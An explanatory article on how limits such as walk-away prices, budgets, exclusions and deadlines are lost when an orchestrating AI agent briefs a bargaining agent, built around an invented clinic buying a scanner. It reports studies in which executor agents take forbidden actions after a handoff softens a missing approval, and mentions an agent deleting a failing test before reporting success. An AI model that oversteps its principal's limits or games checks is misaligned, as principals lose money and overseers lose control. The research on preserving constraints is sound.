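# Loss of Reservation Prices, Budgets and Hard Limits in Delegated Negotiation

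## Delegated bargaining and the limits a principal sets

Delegated bargaining is negotiation that one party conducts on behalf of another, the principal, who bears the result. Estate agents, lawyers and purchasing departments have long bargained for principals, and AI agents (programs that run on a language model and can take actions such as sending messages or placing orders) now do so too. The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) treat such agents as market participants that search, negotiate and transact for people. The agents appeal to firms largely because they can bargain with many small suppliers. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), automation extends bargaining to suppliers that were too expensive for firms to deal with one by one. Because an agent's offers and acceptances directly set the contract terms, a systematic mistake recurs in every contract the agent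 closes.

A principal guards against bad deals by setting limits, which are any conditions a deal must meet to be acceptable. Limits protect the principal only if they reach the agent that finally accepts or refuses an offer, and that may not be the agent the principal spoke to.

Take a clinic, invented for the purpose, that wants a refurbished ultrasound scanner. Its manager gives an AI agent these instructions:

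- Pay at most $18,400 for the scanner. Above that, leasing is better.
- Keep the total, with delivery, installation and tax, to $20,000 or less.
- Do not buy from one particular dealer, whom the manager names.
- Buy only a scanner whose warranty transfers to the clinic.
- Have the scanner working by 14 March.
- The clinic hopes to pay $16,500.

### From the principal to the bargaining agent

The manager talks to the orchestrator, an agent that takes the principal's instructions and divides up the work. The orchestrator can haggle with dealers itself or start a second agent, the bargaining agent, to deal with them. It might do this to approach several dealers at once or to keep long exchanges out of its own working record. The orchestrator sets the bargaining agent's task by writing a brief. Passing a task from one agent to another through a brief, plan or summary is called a handoff.

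How much else the bargaining agent can see depends on the software. In Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, an agent can start another agent, called a "subagent". According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the subagent does not see the user's conversation or the files that the main agent has read. It works from a message in which the main agent summarises the task. In its guide for developers who build their own agents, Anthropic describes the text of that message as the "only channel from parent to subagent".

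Most subagents also load the project's file of standing instructions, so they receive any rule the manager saved there. A rule typed into the conversation reaches a subagent only if the main agent repeats it, unless the subagent is a fork, which inherits the whole conversation. Subagents can also start subagents of their own, down to five levels below the user's conversation, and each level usually adds another brief.

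OpenAI's kit for building agents has the opposite default. The receiving agent takes over the conversation and sees its entire history unless the developer adds a filter. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* also covers a manager-style arrangement, closer to the clinic's case, in which the main agent calls specialists as helpers and stays responsible for the final answer. So the developer decides whether a bargaining agent sees only its brief, and may even prefer that restriction because it keeps the agent from leaking figures left out of the brief.

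*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build working AI agents, includes an example of a detail lost in delegation. In one of its setups, an orchestrator passes coding work to a sub-agent as free text. The orchestrator's own instructions contained the exact name of the data field that would hold uploaded files, but in one case the sub-agent's code looked for the files under three other names, and the finished program never read the contract it was meant to review. That error broke the program, but if the clinic's orchestrator leaves out the $18,400 limit, the bargaining agent can still close a deal, and nothing in the contract will show that there was ever a limit.

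Information can also be lost earlier, when the principal's wishes are first written down. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices, and their answers were used to write a custom prompt for each person's agent. The agents, with $100 each to spend, then haggled over real belongings without human sign-off, which Anthropic does not recommend outside the experiment. In the version of the market that counted, they closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The interviews lasted less than ten minutes and did not always draw out much detail. One agent bought its principal the same model of snowboard he already owned, presumably because he had never thought to rule it out.

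### Four kinds of limit, and a hope

The reservation price, or walk-away price, is the worst price at which a deal is still better than no deal. It is a ceiling for a buyer and a floor for a seller. The clinic's reservation price is $18,400 for the scanner alone.

A budget is the most that the principal may spend in total. The clinic's budget is $20,000, which covers the extras as well as the scanner. Unlike the reservation price, which depends on what a scanner is worth to the clinic, the budget depends on how much money the clinic has set aside.

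Budgets and reservation prices are easily confused because both can be stated as "pay no more than this". In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents buy cars, electronics and real estate from other AI agents. Each buyer agent received a single figure, its budget, and was told to accept only deals within it. The researchers describe this figure as something like an account balance or a spending cap, and warn that an agent that exceeds it "may overdraw the account or exceed the user's willingness to pay". Overdrawing the account breaks a budget, whereas exceeding the user's willingness to pay breaks a reservation price. The highest of the five budgets tested was 120 per cent of the retail price, so a buyer agent could stay within its budget and still pay a fifth more than the listed price. The only thing in the prompt that discouraged this was the instruction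 to get the lowest price it could.

A smaller instance occurred in the Anthropic market, where one participant's agent, looking for a bicycle, told everyone it had "up to $100" for the right one. That was the participant's entire starting allowance. Unless the participant had named the same figure in the interview, it had nothing to do with what a bicycle was worth.

An exclusion is a seller, product or term that the principal refuses at any price. The clinic has two exclusions, since it will not deal with the named dealer or accept a scanner whose warranty stays with the previous owner. A required feature is an exclusion stated positively. For example, "the warranty must transfer" rules out every scanner without a transferable warranty.

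A deadline is the latest date by which a particular event must happen, so it matters which event the date applies to. The clinic needs a working scanner by 14 March. If delivery and installation take ten days, the clinic has to sign by 4 March. An agent that signs on the 14th will get the scanner working ten days late.

The last item on the manager's list, $16,500, is the target price, the price the principal hopes for. It guides the opening offers and the haggling, but it is not a limit, so a deal that misses it can still be good.

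### Where the walk-away price comes from

A reservation price follows from what the principal would do without a deal, which negotiation teachers call the best alternative to a negotiated agreement, or BATNA. *BATNA Basics* (2012), a report from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, sets out four steps: list the alternatives, work out what each is worth, pick the best, and derive from it the worst deal worth accepting.

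The report's worked case concerns a man named Shapiro, who owned 49 per cent of a construction company worth about $20 million. His partner offered $8.5 million for the shares. Shapiro thought $10 million was his fair share, refused, and went to court. His lawyers could have told him that he had a 70 per cent chance of winning $10 million, that he would probably get only $3 million if he lost, and that the case would cost $500,000. The expected value of going to court was therefore

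0.7 × $10m + 0.3 × $3m − $0.5m = $7.4m.

Any offer above $7.4 million was better than a trial. Shapiro treated a target as if it were a reservation price and, by refusing this offer, gave up $1.1 million in expectation.

Sometimes the alternative sets the limit directly. If an identical rug costs $100 at the next stall, a buyer who wants one rug should pay no more than $100 for this one. But the alternative is rarely identical, so the negotiator usually has to work out what it is worth in the terms of the current deal. In another of the Program's cases, a homeowner nearly changed insurers for a premium 30 per cent lower, until he compared the coverage in the two policies and found that his existing insurer had the better offer.

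The clinic's alternative is a lease, so it needs the same translation. Suppose that a comparable scanner leases for $400 a month over four years, which comes to $19,200. The lease includes servicing, and an owner would pay about $800 a year for that, or $3,200 in all. An owner could also sell the scanner after four years, for perhaps $2,400. If delivery, installation and tax cost about the same either way, they drop out of the comparison, and the price at which buying and leasing come out equal is

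$19,200 − $3,200 + $2,400 = $18,400.

Harvard's Program on Negotiation describes the *reservation point* as the point of indifference between accepting the deal and pursuing the alternative. It therefore depends on the terms of both. If the dealer adds a year of free servicing, the most the clinic should pay for the scanner rises from $18,400 to $19,200. If the leasing company instead cuts its rate to $380 a month, the limit falls to $17,440. A bargaining agent that has only the limit, without the calculation behind it, can't make either adjustment.

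### The zone of possible agreement

The zone of possible agreement is the range of deals that both sides prefer to no deal. When only price is negotiated, it runs from the seller's reservation price up to the buyer's. In the Program on Negotiation's example, a job candidate will take $70,000 or more and an employer will pay up to $75,000, so the zone is $70,000 to $75,000.

If the dealer would sell the scanner for as little as $17,000, the zone between dealer and clinic is $17,000 to $18,400. Any price inside it suits both better than walking away, and bargaining decides how they split the $1,400 between the two ends. The clinic's target of $16,500 is below the zone. It is harmless as an opening offer, but an agent that mistook it for the ceiling would walk away from a dealer who would have accepted $17,500. If the dealer's floor were $18,600, there would be no zone, and the right result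 for the clinic would be to lease instead.

The budget can narrow the zone further. The highest price that the clinic can accept for the scanner is the smaller of two figures: $18,400, and $20,000 minus the extras. While the extras come to $1,600 or less, the walk-away price decides. Beyond that, the budget does. An offer of $18,300 with $2,000 of extras is $100 under the walk-away price and $300 over the budget, and an agent that knew only the first limit would accept it. The opposite error is just as possible when the extras are cheap. Five offers show the limits acting separately:

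| Scanner | Extras | Total | Other terms | Acceptable to the clinic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $18,300 | $2,000 | $20,300 | As required | No, $300 over the budget |
| $18,900 | $900 | $19,800 | As required | No, $500 above the walk-away price |
| $16,400 | $1,200 | $17,600 | From the dealer the clinic refuses | No, although it beats the target |
| $17,500 | $1,400 | $18,900 | Working on 20 March | No, six days late |
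| $18,200 | $1,500 | $19,700 | As required | Yes, although it is $1,700 above the target |

### Hard constraints and preferences

All the clinic's limits are hard constraints. A deal that breaks a hard constraint is unacceptable, whatever its other advantages. Preferences rank the remaining deals and allow trade-offs. For example, the clinic might pay $150 more for a newer probe. The bargaining agent's job is to find the best-ranked deal that meets every constraint, and to make no deal if none does.

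Some designers write this distinction into the agent's instructions. The prompt in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) defines the hard limits and the utility (a score for how good a deal is) as separate variables. It forbids any deal with negative utility and requires the agent to identify the limit, recall it and calculate, in that order, before each decision.

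A reservation price needs to be a hard limit even though a small breach does little harm. At $18,450 the clinic is only $50 worse off than with the lease, far less than poor haggling might cost it. Exceeding the budget can be worse if the account is empty and the payment fails, and buying from a dealer with whom the clinic is in dispute may do harm that no discount covers. But the bargaining agent usually cannot see the lease calculation, and the seller always has a reason for another $50. If the agent may decide for itself that a small excess is harmless, the reservation price no longer determines where it stops.

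A more flexible arrangement lets the agent ask the principal for approval. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tests agents that negotiate refunds, bills and sales for a simulated principal under a mandate with two thresholds. The agent may accept on its own any offer that reaches the first threshold, needs the principal's approval for offers between the two, and must never accept one below the second, the reservation value. For a buyer such as the clinic, the mandate might let the agent close at up to $17,500, require it to ask between there and $18,400, and forbid anything higher. Liu bases these rules on agency law, the law on people who act for others. Accepting a deal worse than the reservation value breaches the duty of loyalty, and accepting one in the middle band without approval exceeds the agent's authority. In 30 per cent of the situations the principal tightens the reservation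 value partway through, and in a tenth of the scenarios no acceptable deal exists and the agent should walk away. Every agent in the test has the mandate in its own instructions, but if an orchestrator sat between the principal and the agent, its brief would have to include both thresholds, and the agent's questions would have to go back through it to the principal.

No published experiment seems to follow a walk-away price from a principal's words, through one agent's brief, to the deal that another agent closes. The closest evidence comes from work on handoffs. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), one stage identifies a restriction, such as one on a data export, another describes it in a handoff, and an executor that cannot see the full policy chooses what to do. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) compares one agent that keeps its whole history with a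 chain of agents that inherit only a 300-character note. Other researchers study instructions that contain many constraints at once, or context compaction, which replaces an agent's long working record with a summary so that the agent can continue. Some, like Zhu and Liu, give bargaining agents their limits directly and check whether the agents keep to them. A price is shorter and more exact than most of the restrictions in the handoff experiments, which may make it easier to copy, but an error of one digit changes which deals the agent will take. The failure rates in those experiments therefore don't apply directly to the clinic's $18,400.

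## Omission, softening, rounding and other ways a limit is lost

A limit separates the deals a principal would accept from those the principal would refuse. It survives a handoff if the bargaining agent, working from its brief, separates them in the same way. If the agent treats a deal as acceptable when the principal would refuse it, the handoff has loosened a limit, and the agent may sign that deal. A handoff can also tighten a limit, in which case the agent may walk away from a deal the principal wanted.

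Omitting a limit from a brief can make a bargaining agent both refuse deals the buyer would take and accept deals that break the budget. If a clinic's orchestrator writes "at most $18,000 for the scanner" and leaves out the $20,000 total budget, the agent will refuse a scanner at $18,200 with $1,500 of extras, which the clinic would buy. It will accept one at $17,900 with $2,500 of extras, which comes to $20,400 and exceeds the budget.

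Rewording a limit doesn't change it if the new wording allows the same deals. "Pay at most $18,400" and "walk away from anything above $18,400" are the same limit. But an exact copy can still lose the limit if the context changes. For example, a manager might say "pay at most $18,400 for it", meaning the scanner alone. If the orchestrator copies that sentence under a description of the purchase as a scanner with delivery and installation, the cap applies to the whole package.

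B is what the agent believes its brief permits before the seller has made any argument. An agent may understand a limit perfectly and then give way under pressure, but the handoff does not cause that failure.

### The parts of a limit

Six things determine which deals the clinic's walk-away price lets through, and an orchestrator can get any of them wrong.

| Part | In the clinic's walk-away price | A change that loses it |
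|---|---|---|
| Quantity | The price of the scanner alone | The price with delivery and tax |
| Number | $18,400 | $18,000 |
| Direction | A maximum | A bare figure, without "at most" |
| Scope | One scanner, in this purchase | Every scanner the agent finds |
| Force | A deal above it is unacceptable | "Ideally" |
| Who may waive it | The manager | The bargaining agent |

An exclusion has no number, and a deadline has a date in its place, but the other parts apply to both.

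Whether a limit is a maximum or a minimum is probably the hardest part to lose, because readers infer it themselves. Chris Cummins (*Snippets*, *Special issue in honor of Uli Sauerland*, 2019) discusses the sentence "You can have 2000 calories a day without putting on weight". Nothing in it marks 2,000 as a maximum, but background knowledge may lead people to read it that way. A buyer's agent that reads "Price: $18,400" can likewise take the figure as a maximum. That inference is less safe if the agent is also selling the clinic's old scanner, because the figure could then be a minimum.

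Other researchers have drawn up similar lists for other kinds of restriction. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, propose a signed record for each rule that a group of agents must obey. The record ties the rule's text to a test that software can run, and adds a scope, a priority for settling conflicts, an expiry time and a version number. The expiry time and version number would help the clinic, whose $18,400 limit goes out of date as soon as the leasing company changes its rate. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* covers actions that must wait for approval and breaks the restriction into a stop label, the missing prerequisite, the person who can supply it, and a fallback. The clinic's fallback is the lease, and an agent that knows about it knows that walking away is a reasonable result.

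### A degraded brief

Suppose the orchestrator condenses the manager's instructions into this:

> We need a refurbished ultrasound scanner. Around $18,000, some flexibility up to $20,000. Warranty preferred, delivery mid-March.

An agent with this brief could accept all five offers in the earlier table, although the clinic would refuse four of them. Every phrase in the brief is based on the manager's instructions, and a busy colleague might write the same thing.

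The orchestrator has rounded the $18,400 walk-away price to $18,000 and turned the $20,000 total budget into the upper end of a range for the scanner's price. The gap between $18,400 and $20,000 was meant to cover delivery, installation and tax. The agent can now pay $19,900 for the scanner, which is $1,500 above the walk-away price, and another $2,000 for those extras, which puts the total $1,900 over budget. The phrase "some flexibility" also gives the agent a permission that the manager never gave.

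"Warranty preferred" turns a requirement into a preference, so the agent can trade the warranty for a discount. It also drops the condition that the warranty must transfer, so a scanner whose warranty stays with the previous owner still satisfies the preference.

The date has a similar problem. The manager wanted a working scanner by 14 March, but the brief calls only for delivery in "mid-March", which a seller might take to mean the 16th. If installation takes two days, the scanner starts work on the 18th, four days late. Restoring the exact date but not the word "working" would still leave it two days late.

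The brief no longer mentions the dealer the clinic refuses to use. This omission is harder for the bargaining agent to notice than a softened requirement. An agent that reads "warranty preferred" can ask how strongly the clinic prefers it, but nothing in the brief would prompt it to ask about a dealer.

The brief also leaves out the $16,500 target and the lease. Losing them doesn't change which deals the agent may accept, but it can lead to a worse deal, because an agent working from "around $18,000" has little reason to open at $16,000.

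### Targets mistaken for limits, and budgets copied in full

The orchestrator could instead have written "budget $16,500", which turns the target into a limit and makes the agent refuse good deals. The reverse mistake is to write "aim for $18,400", which loosens the limit because an agent aiming for $18,400 may accept $18,900 as close enough.

Only a few words separate the two figures in the manager's instructions. The clinic "hopes" to pay $16,500 and will pay "at most" $18,400. There is some evidence that AI agents drop words like "hopes". In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed an invented 195-word news story along a chain of 100 agents, each of which had to share the important parts with the next. Over 100 runs, an average of 8.8 of the 26 tracked details reached the end, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. Names, places and the main sum of money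 were among the details that lasted, while hedges, such as a remark that the budget was "likely to increase", were among those that disappeared quickly. By that pattern, $16,500 would survive better than "hopes". But the agents were free to choose what mattered, and a single briefing is much shorter than a chain of 100 retellings, so the study is better evidence of which details are easily lost than of how often a brief loses them.

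A budget can also be exceeded when every copy of it is exact. Suppose the orchestrator starts three bargaining agents, one for each of three dealers, and tells each that the total budget is $20,000. Each agent signs for a scanner at $18,200 plus $1,500 of extras. No agent has broken its limit, but the clinic has spent $59,100 and owns two scanners it doesn't need.

The error here was in the limit's scope. The $20,000 covered all the clinic's spending on the purchase, but each brief applied it to a single agent. When several agents bargain at once, the definition of survival therefore has to compare combinations of deals, because a deal that is acceptable alone may be unacceptable alongside another. Dividing the money doesn't help, since no dealer will sell a scanner for a third of $20,000. The agents need a rule that only one of them may sign, or a shared figure that falls as soon as one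 of them commits. Li and colleagues include "remaining budgets" in a record that software checks before any critical action. Their budgets help control the flow of sensitive information, but a record of money spent could work the same way.

### Available information and binding information

A requirement can remain in a brief without restricting the agent that receives it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* distinguishes *semantic availability* (the information is still there) from *operational preservation* (it still restricts what the next agent may do). In its main example, an agent has to send a vendor summary outside the company before a deadline. A reviewing agent correctly notes that the required security approval is missing. The handoff still mentions the approval, but describes it as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The executing agent acknowledges that the approval is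 missing and asks to send the summary anyway, although nobody has granted any permission since the review.

The study describes five kinds of rewriting that can have this effect, and each could turn up in a brief from the clinic's orchestrator:

- Compression shortens the record, and "the warranty must transfer" becomes "check warranty".
- Plan assimilation puts the plan ahead of the restriction, as in "close on Friday, then sort out the warranty".
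- Ownership deferral leaves the check to whoever comes next: "Someone should clear the total with the clinic before payment."
- Precedent substitution puts a similar past case in place of a current permission: "The clinic went to $19,500 for its last scanner."
- Convergence repeats reassurance until the objection looks like a minority view: "The other agents all see the warranty as a small point."

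The restrictions in the study are missing approvals, which differ slightly from a price ceiling. A ceiling may hold up better than an approval requirement because an agent can compare an offer with $18,400 without asking anyone. But an orchestrator can still turn the ceiling into advice by calling it a "guideline."

Li and colleagues use the term *constraint drift* for the loss of a safety constraint's "operational force" as agents remember, delegate, communicate and act. By their definition, a constraint has operational force if it is available when the agent acts, tied to the authority under which the agent acts, checkable against what the action would do, and possible to reconstruct afterwards. "Some flexibility up to $20,000" is available to the clinic's agent, but nobody could tell for certain from that phrase whether an offer of $19,200 is allowed.

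They distinguish five overlapping kinds of drift, mostly with examples from programming. In memory drift, an agent stores or retrieves a rule imprecisely, so that "do not delete outside auth" (the login code) becomes "clean up irrelevant files". In authority drift, permission widens as it is passed down, as when the clinic's brief includes flexibility that nobody granted. In information-flow drift, sensitive content reaches a channel it shouldn't. In accountability drift, an action is recorded without the evidence that would justify it. In utility-induced drift, a system gets better at its task by treating constraints as obstacles, for example by deleting a failing test before reporting success. A bargaining agent that has learned to value closed deals might treat a ceiling the same way.

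Constraint drift covers more than lost limits. If the clinic's agent lets slip to the dealer that it can go to $18,400, that is information-flow drift, but the agent will still accept and refuse the same deals. The harm is that the dealer now has a reason to hold out for $18,400. Li and colleagues say little about tightened limits, and nearly all their examples involve permitting too much. That focus is natural for safety rules, since a slightly overcautious agent seldom does much damage, but a refused deal can be a real loss for a buyer. The paper is mainly an argument. Its one empirical study replays cases of leaked private information, so the study supports the general idea better than any claim about prices.

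### Why a round number invites a loose reading

Rounding seems the most harmless change in the clinic's brief. The linguist Krifka opens *Approximate Interpretations of Number Words* with a Swiss road sign that warns drivers of a stop sign in 103 metres. Visitors find it comically precise, but would think nothing of a sign that gave the distance as 100 metres. He calls this tendency to take round numbers as approximate "round numbers, round interpretations".

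Krifka explains why listeners take round numbers loosely by the choices open to the speaker. Suppose a speaker has to report a whole number between 1 and 100, all equally probable, and may report it exactly or to within about a tenth. If the speaker says "thirty-eight", the listener concludes that the number is exactly 38, because a speaker who meant it loosely could have used the shorter "forty". "Forty" fits an exact 40, which has a probability of 0.01, but it also fits a loose report of any number near 40, which Krifka puts at 0.08, so the loose reading is more likely. *The Rationality of Round Interpretation* builds on the same point and shows that using a round number considerably raises the probability that the speaker meant an approximation.

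Whether a number counts as round depends on the scale as well as on the length of the word. Krifka notes that people take "forty-five minutes" as approximate and "forty minutes" as exact, although "forty-five" is longer, because three quarters of an hour is a natural unit. By the same reasoning, a dealer would probably treat "delivery in two weeks" as more flexible than "delivery in thirteen days".

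On this account, an orchestrator that writes $18,000 for $18,400 lowers the figure by $400 and also replaces a number that seems carefully chosen with one the reader may treat as flexible. If the reader assumes that someone rounded to the nearest thousand, the original limit could have been anything from $17,500 to just under $18,500.

But Krifka also gives an exception for bargaining. Someone who offers a car for one thousand euros will not be satisfied with less just because the number is round. Krifka takes context to determine whether a round number is approximate or exact, and a price in a negotiation calls for precision.

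More recent experiments cast doubt on the general tendency itself. Katzir and Ariel (2026), in *Don't overthink! Round number expressions are interpreted sharp*, asked native English speakers about sentences such as "There are 30 marbles in the red bowl". People were more willing to call a sentence a reasonable description of a slightly different fact if its number was round, so they do recognise that speakers round. But when 236 people judged whether, according to the speaker, there were "27–33 marbles", only 10 per cent of answers accepted the range for a plain number, round or not, against 86 per cent for "about 30". A second version replaced the range with "close to 30", and acceptance for plain numbers rose to 37 per cent, against 87 per cent with "about". Round numbers were again read no more loosely than others. The experiments used small counts of objects and gave no reason why the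 number mattered, and the researchers note that measurements may behave differently. Even so, the results suggest that "around" loosens the limit in the clinic's brief more than the round figure after it does.

"Around" also doesn't set an exact cutoff. *On the Optimality of Vagueness* (2020) models "around" followed by a round number as a signal that nearby values are more likely than remote ones. That is useful for an estimate, such as the number of guests at a party, but close to useless for a limit, because the agent has to know at which dollar to stop.

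The words before a number can rule out a loose reading or allow one. *An Alternative Account of Imprecision*, by Solt, deals with cases such as "Mary arrived at 3:00", which tolerates a few minutes either way. Solt also noticed that comparisons remove this tolerance, a point Cummins takes up in his article in Snippets. "More than 100 people attended" is false if 99 came, even though "100 people attended" might be accepted. However, "no more than about 100 people attended" can be true if 101 came. For the clinic, "no more than $18,400" is therefore a firm wording and "no more than about $18,400" is not, even though the figure is exact in both.

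### How language models treat the numbers

A bargaining agent may interpret numbers differently from people. In *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025) gave three models short scenes in which someone tells a friend what a kettle, a watch or a laptop cost, and asked how likely various true prices were. People in an earlier study had leaned slightly towards exact readings for precise prices such as $51. The models instead leaned strongly towards exact readings for round prices such as $50. Their estimates of what the objects cost were roughly right, and giving them a worked example of the listener's reasoning brought two of the three noticeably closer to human answers.

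The models in that test (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) are now old, and current ones may differ. But the finding suggests that two agents can tighten a limit together without either doing anything that looks strange on its own. If an orchestrator writes "$18,000" as a convenient approximation and the bargaining agent takes it literally, the limit becomes $400 tighter.

When an instruction gives a vague word instead of a number, the model has to choose the number. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) told Claude Haiku 4.5 to increase the share of a worker's time spent on a task, using one of ten words from "slightly" to "drastically". When the instructions gave no starting share, the ten words produced only five different typical answers, and "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all led to 50 per cent. When the instructions included the current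 share, the answer depended far more on that share than on the word. From a starting share of 75 per cent, all ten words led to 80 per cent.

"Some flexibility" could work in the same way. If it does, the size of the concession will depend on the other figures the agent sees, such as the $20,000 in the brief or the dealer's latest price. This extrapolates from one model and one invented task with no seller in it. In the same experiment, the model reproduced exact numbers correctly whenever the instructions contained them. Only 20 of the 6,620 runs had such instructions, but they are consistent with the advice to write $18,400.

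No published study appears to measure how often a language model rounds or changes a limit when it writes a brief, so it is unclear whether orchestrators do write $18,400. The closest work is on summaries and relayed messages. *Lost Before Translation* tracked whether figures were still present, not how models alter them. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) had models pass facts along a chain with instructions to reproduce them faithfully. The content didn't drift with strong models, but with a weaker model the results varied much more with the format of the message. Once a planted error had entered the weaker model's messages, it was still there three steps later in 83 to 100 per cent of chains. Later agents are therefore unlikely to correct a figure that an earlier one got wrong, and they would not have the original to check it against.

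Some models also add figures. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), a model with extra training on financial texts wrote polished summaries that often contained numbers the source did not support. A brief with an invented ceiling would be worse than one with no ceiling, because an agent that lacks a ceiling can ask for it.

An automatic check on the brief might not catch any of this. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, designed a score for how faithful summaries are, which treats numbers within 5 per cent of each other as a match to allow for legitimate rounding. Applied to the clinic's $18,400, that tolerance would pass anything from $17,480 to $19,320. The score also links each number to the phrase it belongs to, but only to choose between several matching numbers, so it would count $20,000 as correct even if the orchestrator had moved it from the total to the scanner.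 Five per cent is a sensible allowance for someone reading the news, and the researchers tested the score on news, medical, legal and financial texts. A limit needs a stricter test, because the dealer's next offer may be only $50 above it.

### Hard cases

Rounding down a buyer's ceiling can make the agent miss worthwhile deals. If the clinic's limit is $18,400 but the brief reads "at most $18,000", the clinic can't overpay, and it may even get a better price from a dealer who would sell for $17,000. But the agent will refuse deals between $18,000 and $18,400, so by the definition above the limit has not survived. If the dealer's floor is $18,200, the clinic ends up leasing and is $200 worse off than if it had bought at that price. An orchestrator may also lower the ceiling on purpose, which raises other questions. For a principal who is selling, rounding down is dangerous because a floor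 of $18,400 that becomes $18,000 allows the agent to sell too cheaply.

A limit that the principal never stated is harder to judge. The employee in Anthropic's market whose agent bought him a second copy of his own snowboard had such a limit. If P is what the principal would really accept, a limit was lost, but it was lost in the interview, and no later brief could have preserved it. It is therefore fairer to judge a handoff against what the orchestrator knew or could have worked out. If the orchestrator knew that delivery and installation take ten days, a brief that gives only the 14 March deadline is accurate but incomplete, because the bargaining agent may still sign too late.

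Sometimes the principal's wishes are incomplete. The clinic has ruled out one dealer, but the manager didn't say whether that includes a broker who resells the dealer's machines, so there is no definite set P to compare with. If the orchestrator copies the exclusion word for word, it passes the uncertainty on to an agent that knows less about the clinic. If it writes "the dealer itself only", it decides for the manager. The sensible course is to ask the manager or, if that isn't possible, to tell the bargaining agent that the question is open and that it shouldn't sign with a broker until someone has answered.

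Then there is the brief that contains the right limit and an instruction that undoes it:

> The ceiling is $18,400. Getting this scanner is the priority, so don't lose it over a few hundred dollars.

The text still contains "$18,400", with the correct quantity and direction, but the added sentence lets the bargaining agent waive the ceiling. Whether the limit survives then depends on the agent. One that gives precedence to explicit numbers will stop at $18,400, while one that follows the more recent sentence will pay $18,800.

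Whether a limit survives therefore depends on both the brief and the agent that reads it, so inspecting the brief alone isn't enough to tell. The contract isn't enough either, because if the dealer happens to agree to $17,200, an agent with the contradictory brief and an agent with a sound one will sign the same deal.

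## What happens to limits when one agent briefs another

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, the study that separates available from binding information, also contains the most detailed experiment on how handoffs weaken restrictions and how to restore them. The researchers weakened the restrictions on purpose, so the experiment shows what a badly written brief can do but not how often agents write one.

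### An experiment with missing approvals

Each task gives a group of agents an office job they are not yet allowed to finish, such as sharing a restricted document or exporting customer data. The approval they need is missing, has expired or covers something else. The researchers call this kind of condition a *blocker*, and it forbids a particular action until someone resolves it. Every task also has a permitted alternative, such as requesting the approval. The tasks are invented, and the agents choose from a fixed list of actions.

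Each run has three stages:

1. A reviewer reads the full record, including the policy, and identifies the blocker.
2. A writer turns the review into a handoff, which consists of some text, a recommended action and labels such as whether a blocker is active.
3. An executor reads the handoff and chooses an action. It also sees the goal and any notes that press it to hurry, but it can't see the policy or find out whether anyone has granted the approval.

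The experiment covered 1,296 runs across six model configurations (five models, one tested with and without its reasoning mode). The reviewer identified the blocker correctly in every run, and nobody granted an approval, so if the executor went ahead, the restriction had lost its force between the review and the action.

In the control runs, the handoff repeated the blocker in full. In the other runs, the researchers had the writer apply one of the five kinds of rewriting described earlier, such as compressing the record or leaving the approval to a later agent. A checker then judged whether the handoff still required approval before the action, and the researchers recorded whether the executor chose the forbidden action.

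| Treatment of the blocker in the handoff | Runs | Handoffs that no longer blocked the action | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated in full (controls) | 336 | 0% | 0% |
| Left to a later agent | 120 | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Replaced by a similar past case | 120 | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Compressed over several steps | 72 | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Compressed, with its main fields kept | 72 | 27.8% | 0% |
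| Fitted into an existing plan | 72 | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Surrounded by repeated assurances of low risk | 72 | 76.4% | 33.3% |

The controls show that the executors could follow a blocker when they received one. The other rows show that a correct review gives little protection if the next agent rewrites it. In one compressed handoff, an approval for one support ticket was treated as covering a copy of that ticket because the summary left out that the approval was not transferable.

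### Why a damaged handoff doesn't always cause a forbidden action

Compression over several steps damaged nearly every handoff, but it led to forbidden actions only about half as often as leaving the approval to a later agent did. According to the researchers, this is because the action depends on both the handoff and how the executor uses it.

The parts that went missing suggest a more specific reason. Of the handoffs compressed over several steps, 86.1 per cent lost the instruction to stop but only 54.2 per cent lost the permitted alternative, so many executors still had a safe option. A handoff that leaves the approval to someone else is worse because it gives the executor a reason to go ahead now. This is an inference from the pattern of losses, and the two sets of runs also differ in design. In the runs that left the approval to a later agent, the writer produced one handoff. In the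 runs that compressed the handoff over several steps, a model simulated the whole sequence of stages in one response. This difference in design may partly explain the gap between 76.7 and 97.2 per cent.

A separate test compared milder and heavier compression, with 48 runs for each procedure. A light, one-step summary damaged 25 per cent of the handoffs and caused no forbidden actions. An ordinary two-step handoff damaged all of them, and the executor took the forbidden action in 54.2 per cent of runs. That rate was 83.3 per cent with three steps and 79.2 per cent with four. The longer procedures also added language about a consensus to deliver, so the number of steps may not be the only cause. The rate in the main experiment was 31.9 per cent, which shows how much the result depends on how the researchers set up the compression.

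A brief can misstate a price limit without causing a bad purchase. Suppose an orchestrator writes "up to $20,000 for the scanner" when the clinic's walk-away price is $18,400. If half of the dealers' final offers are at or below $18,400, three in ten are between $18,400 and $20,000, and the rest are higher, then in three negotiations out of ten the bargaining agent makes a purchase the clinic would refuse, even though all ten briefs contain the same error. Checking only the contracts would therefore underestimate how often the orchestrator fails to pass on the correct limit.

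### Repairing the brief or warning its reader

The researchers then gave each of 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, to two executors. As one remedy, they restored the missing parts of the blocker to the handoff. As the other, they left the handoff alone and changed the executor's instructions or the permission information it could see.

| Change | Executor recognised the blocker | Forbidden actions |
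|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four parts restored | 99.2% | 0% |
| All restored except the instruction to stop | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| All restored except the missing approval | 90.6% | 0% |
| All restored except who can grant it | 92.2% | 0% |
| All restored except the permitted alternative | 91.4% | 0% |
| Executor told to check for visible authorisation | 77.3% | 1.6% |
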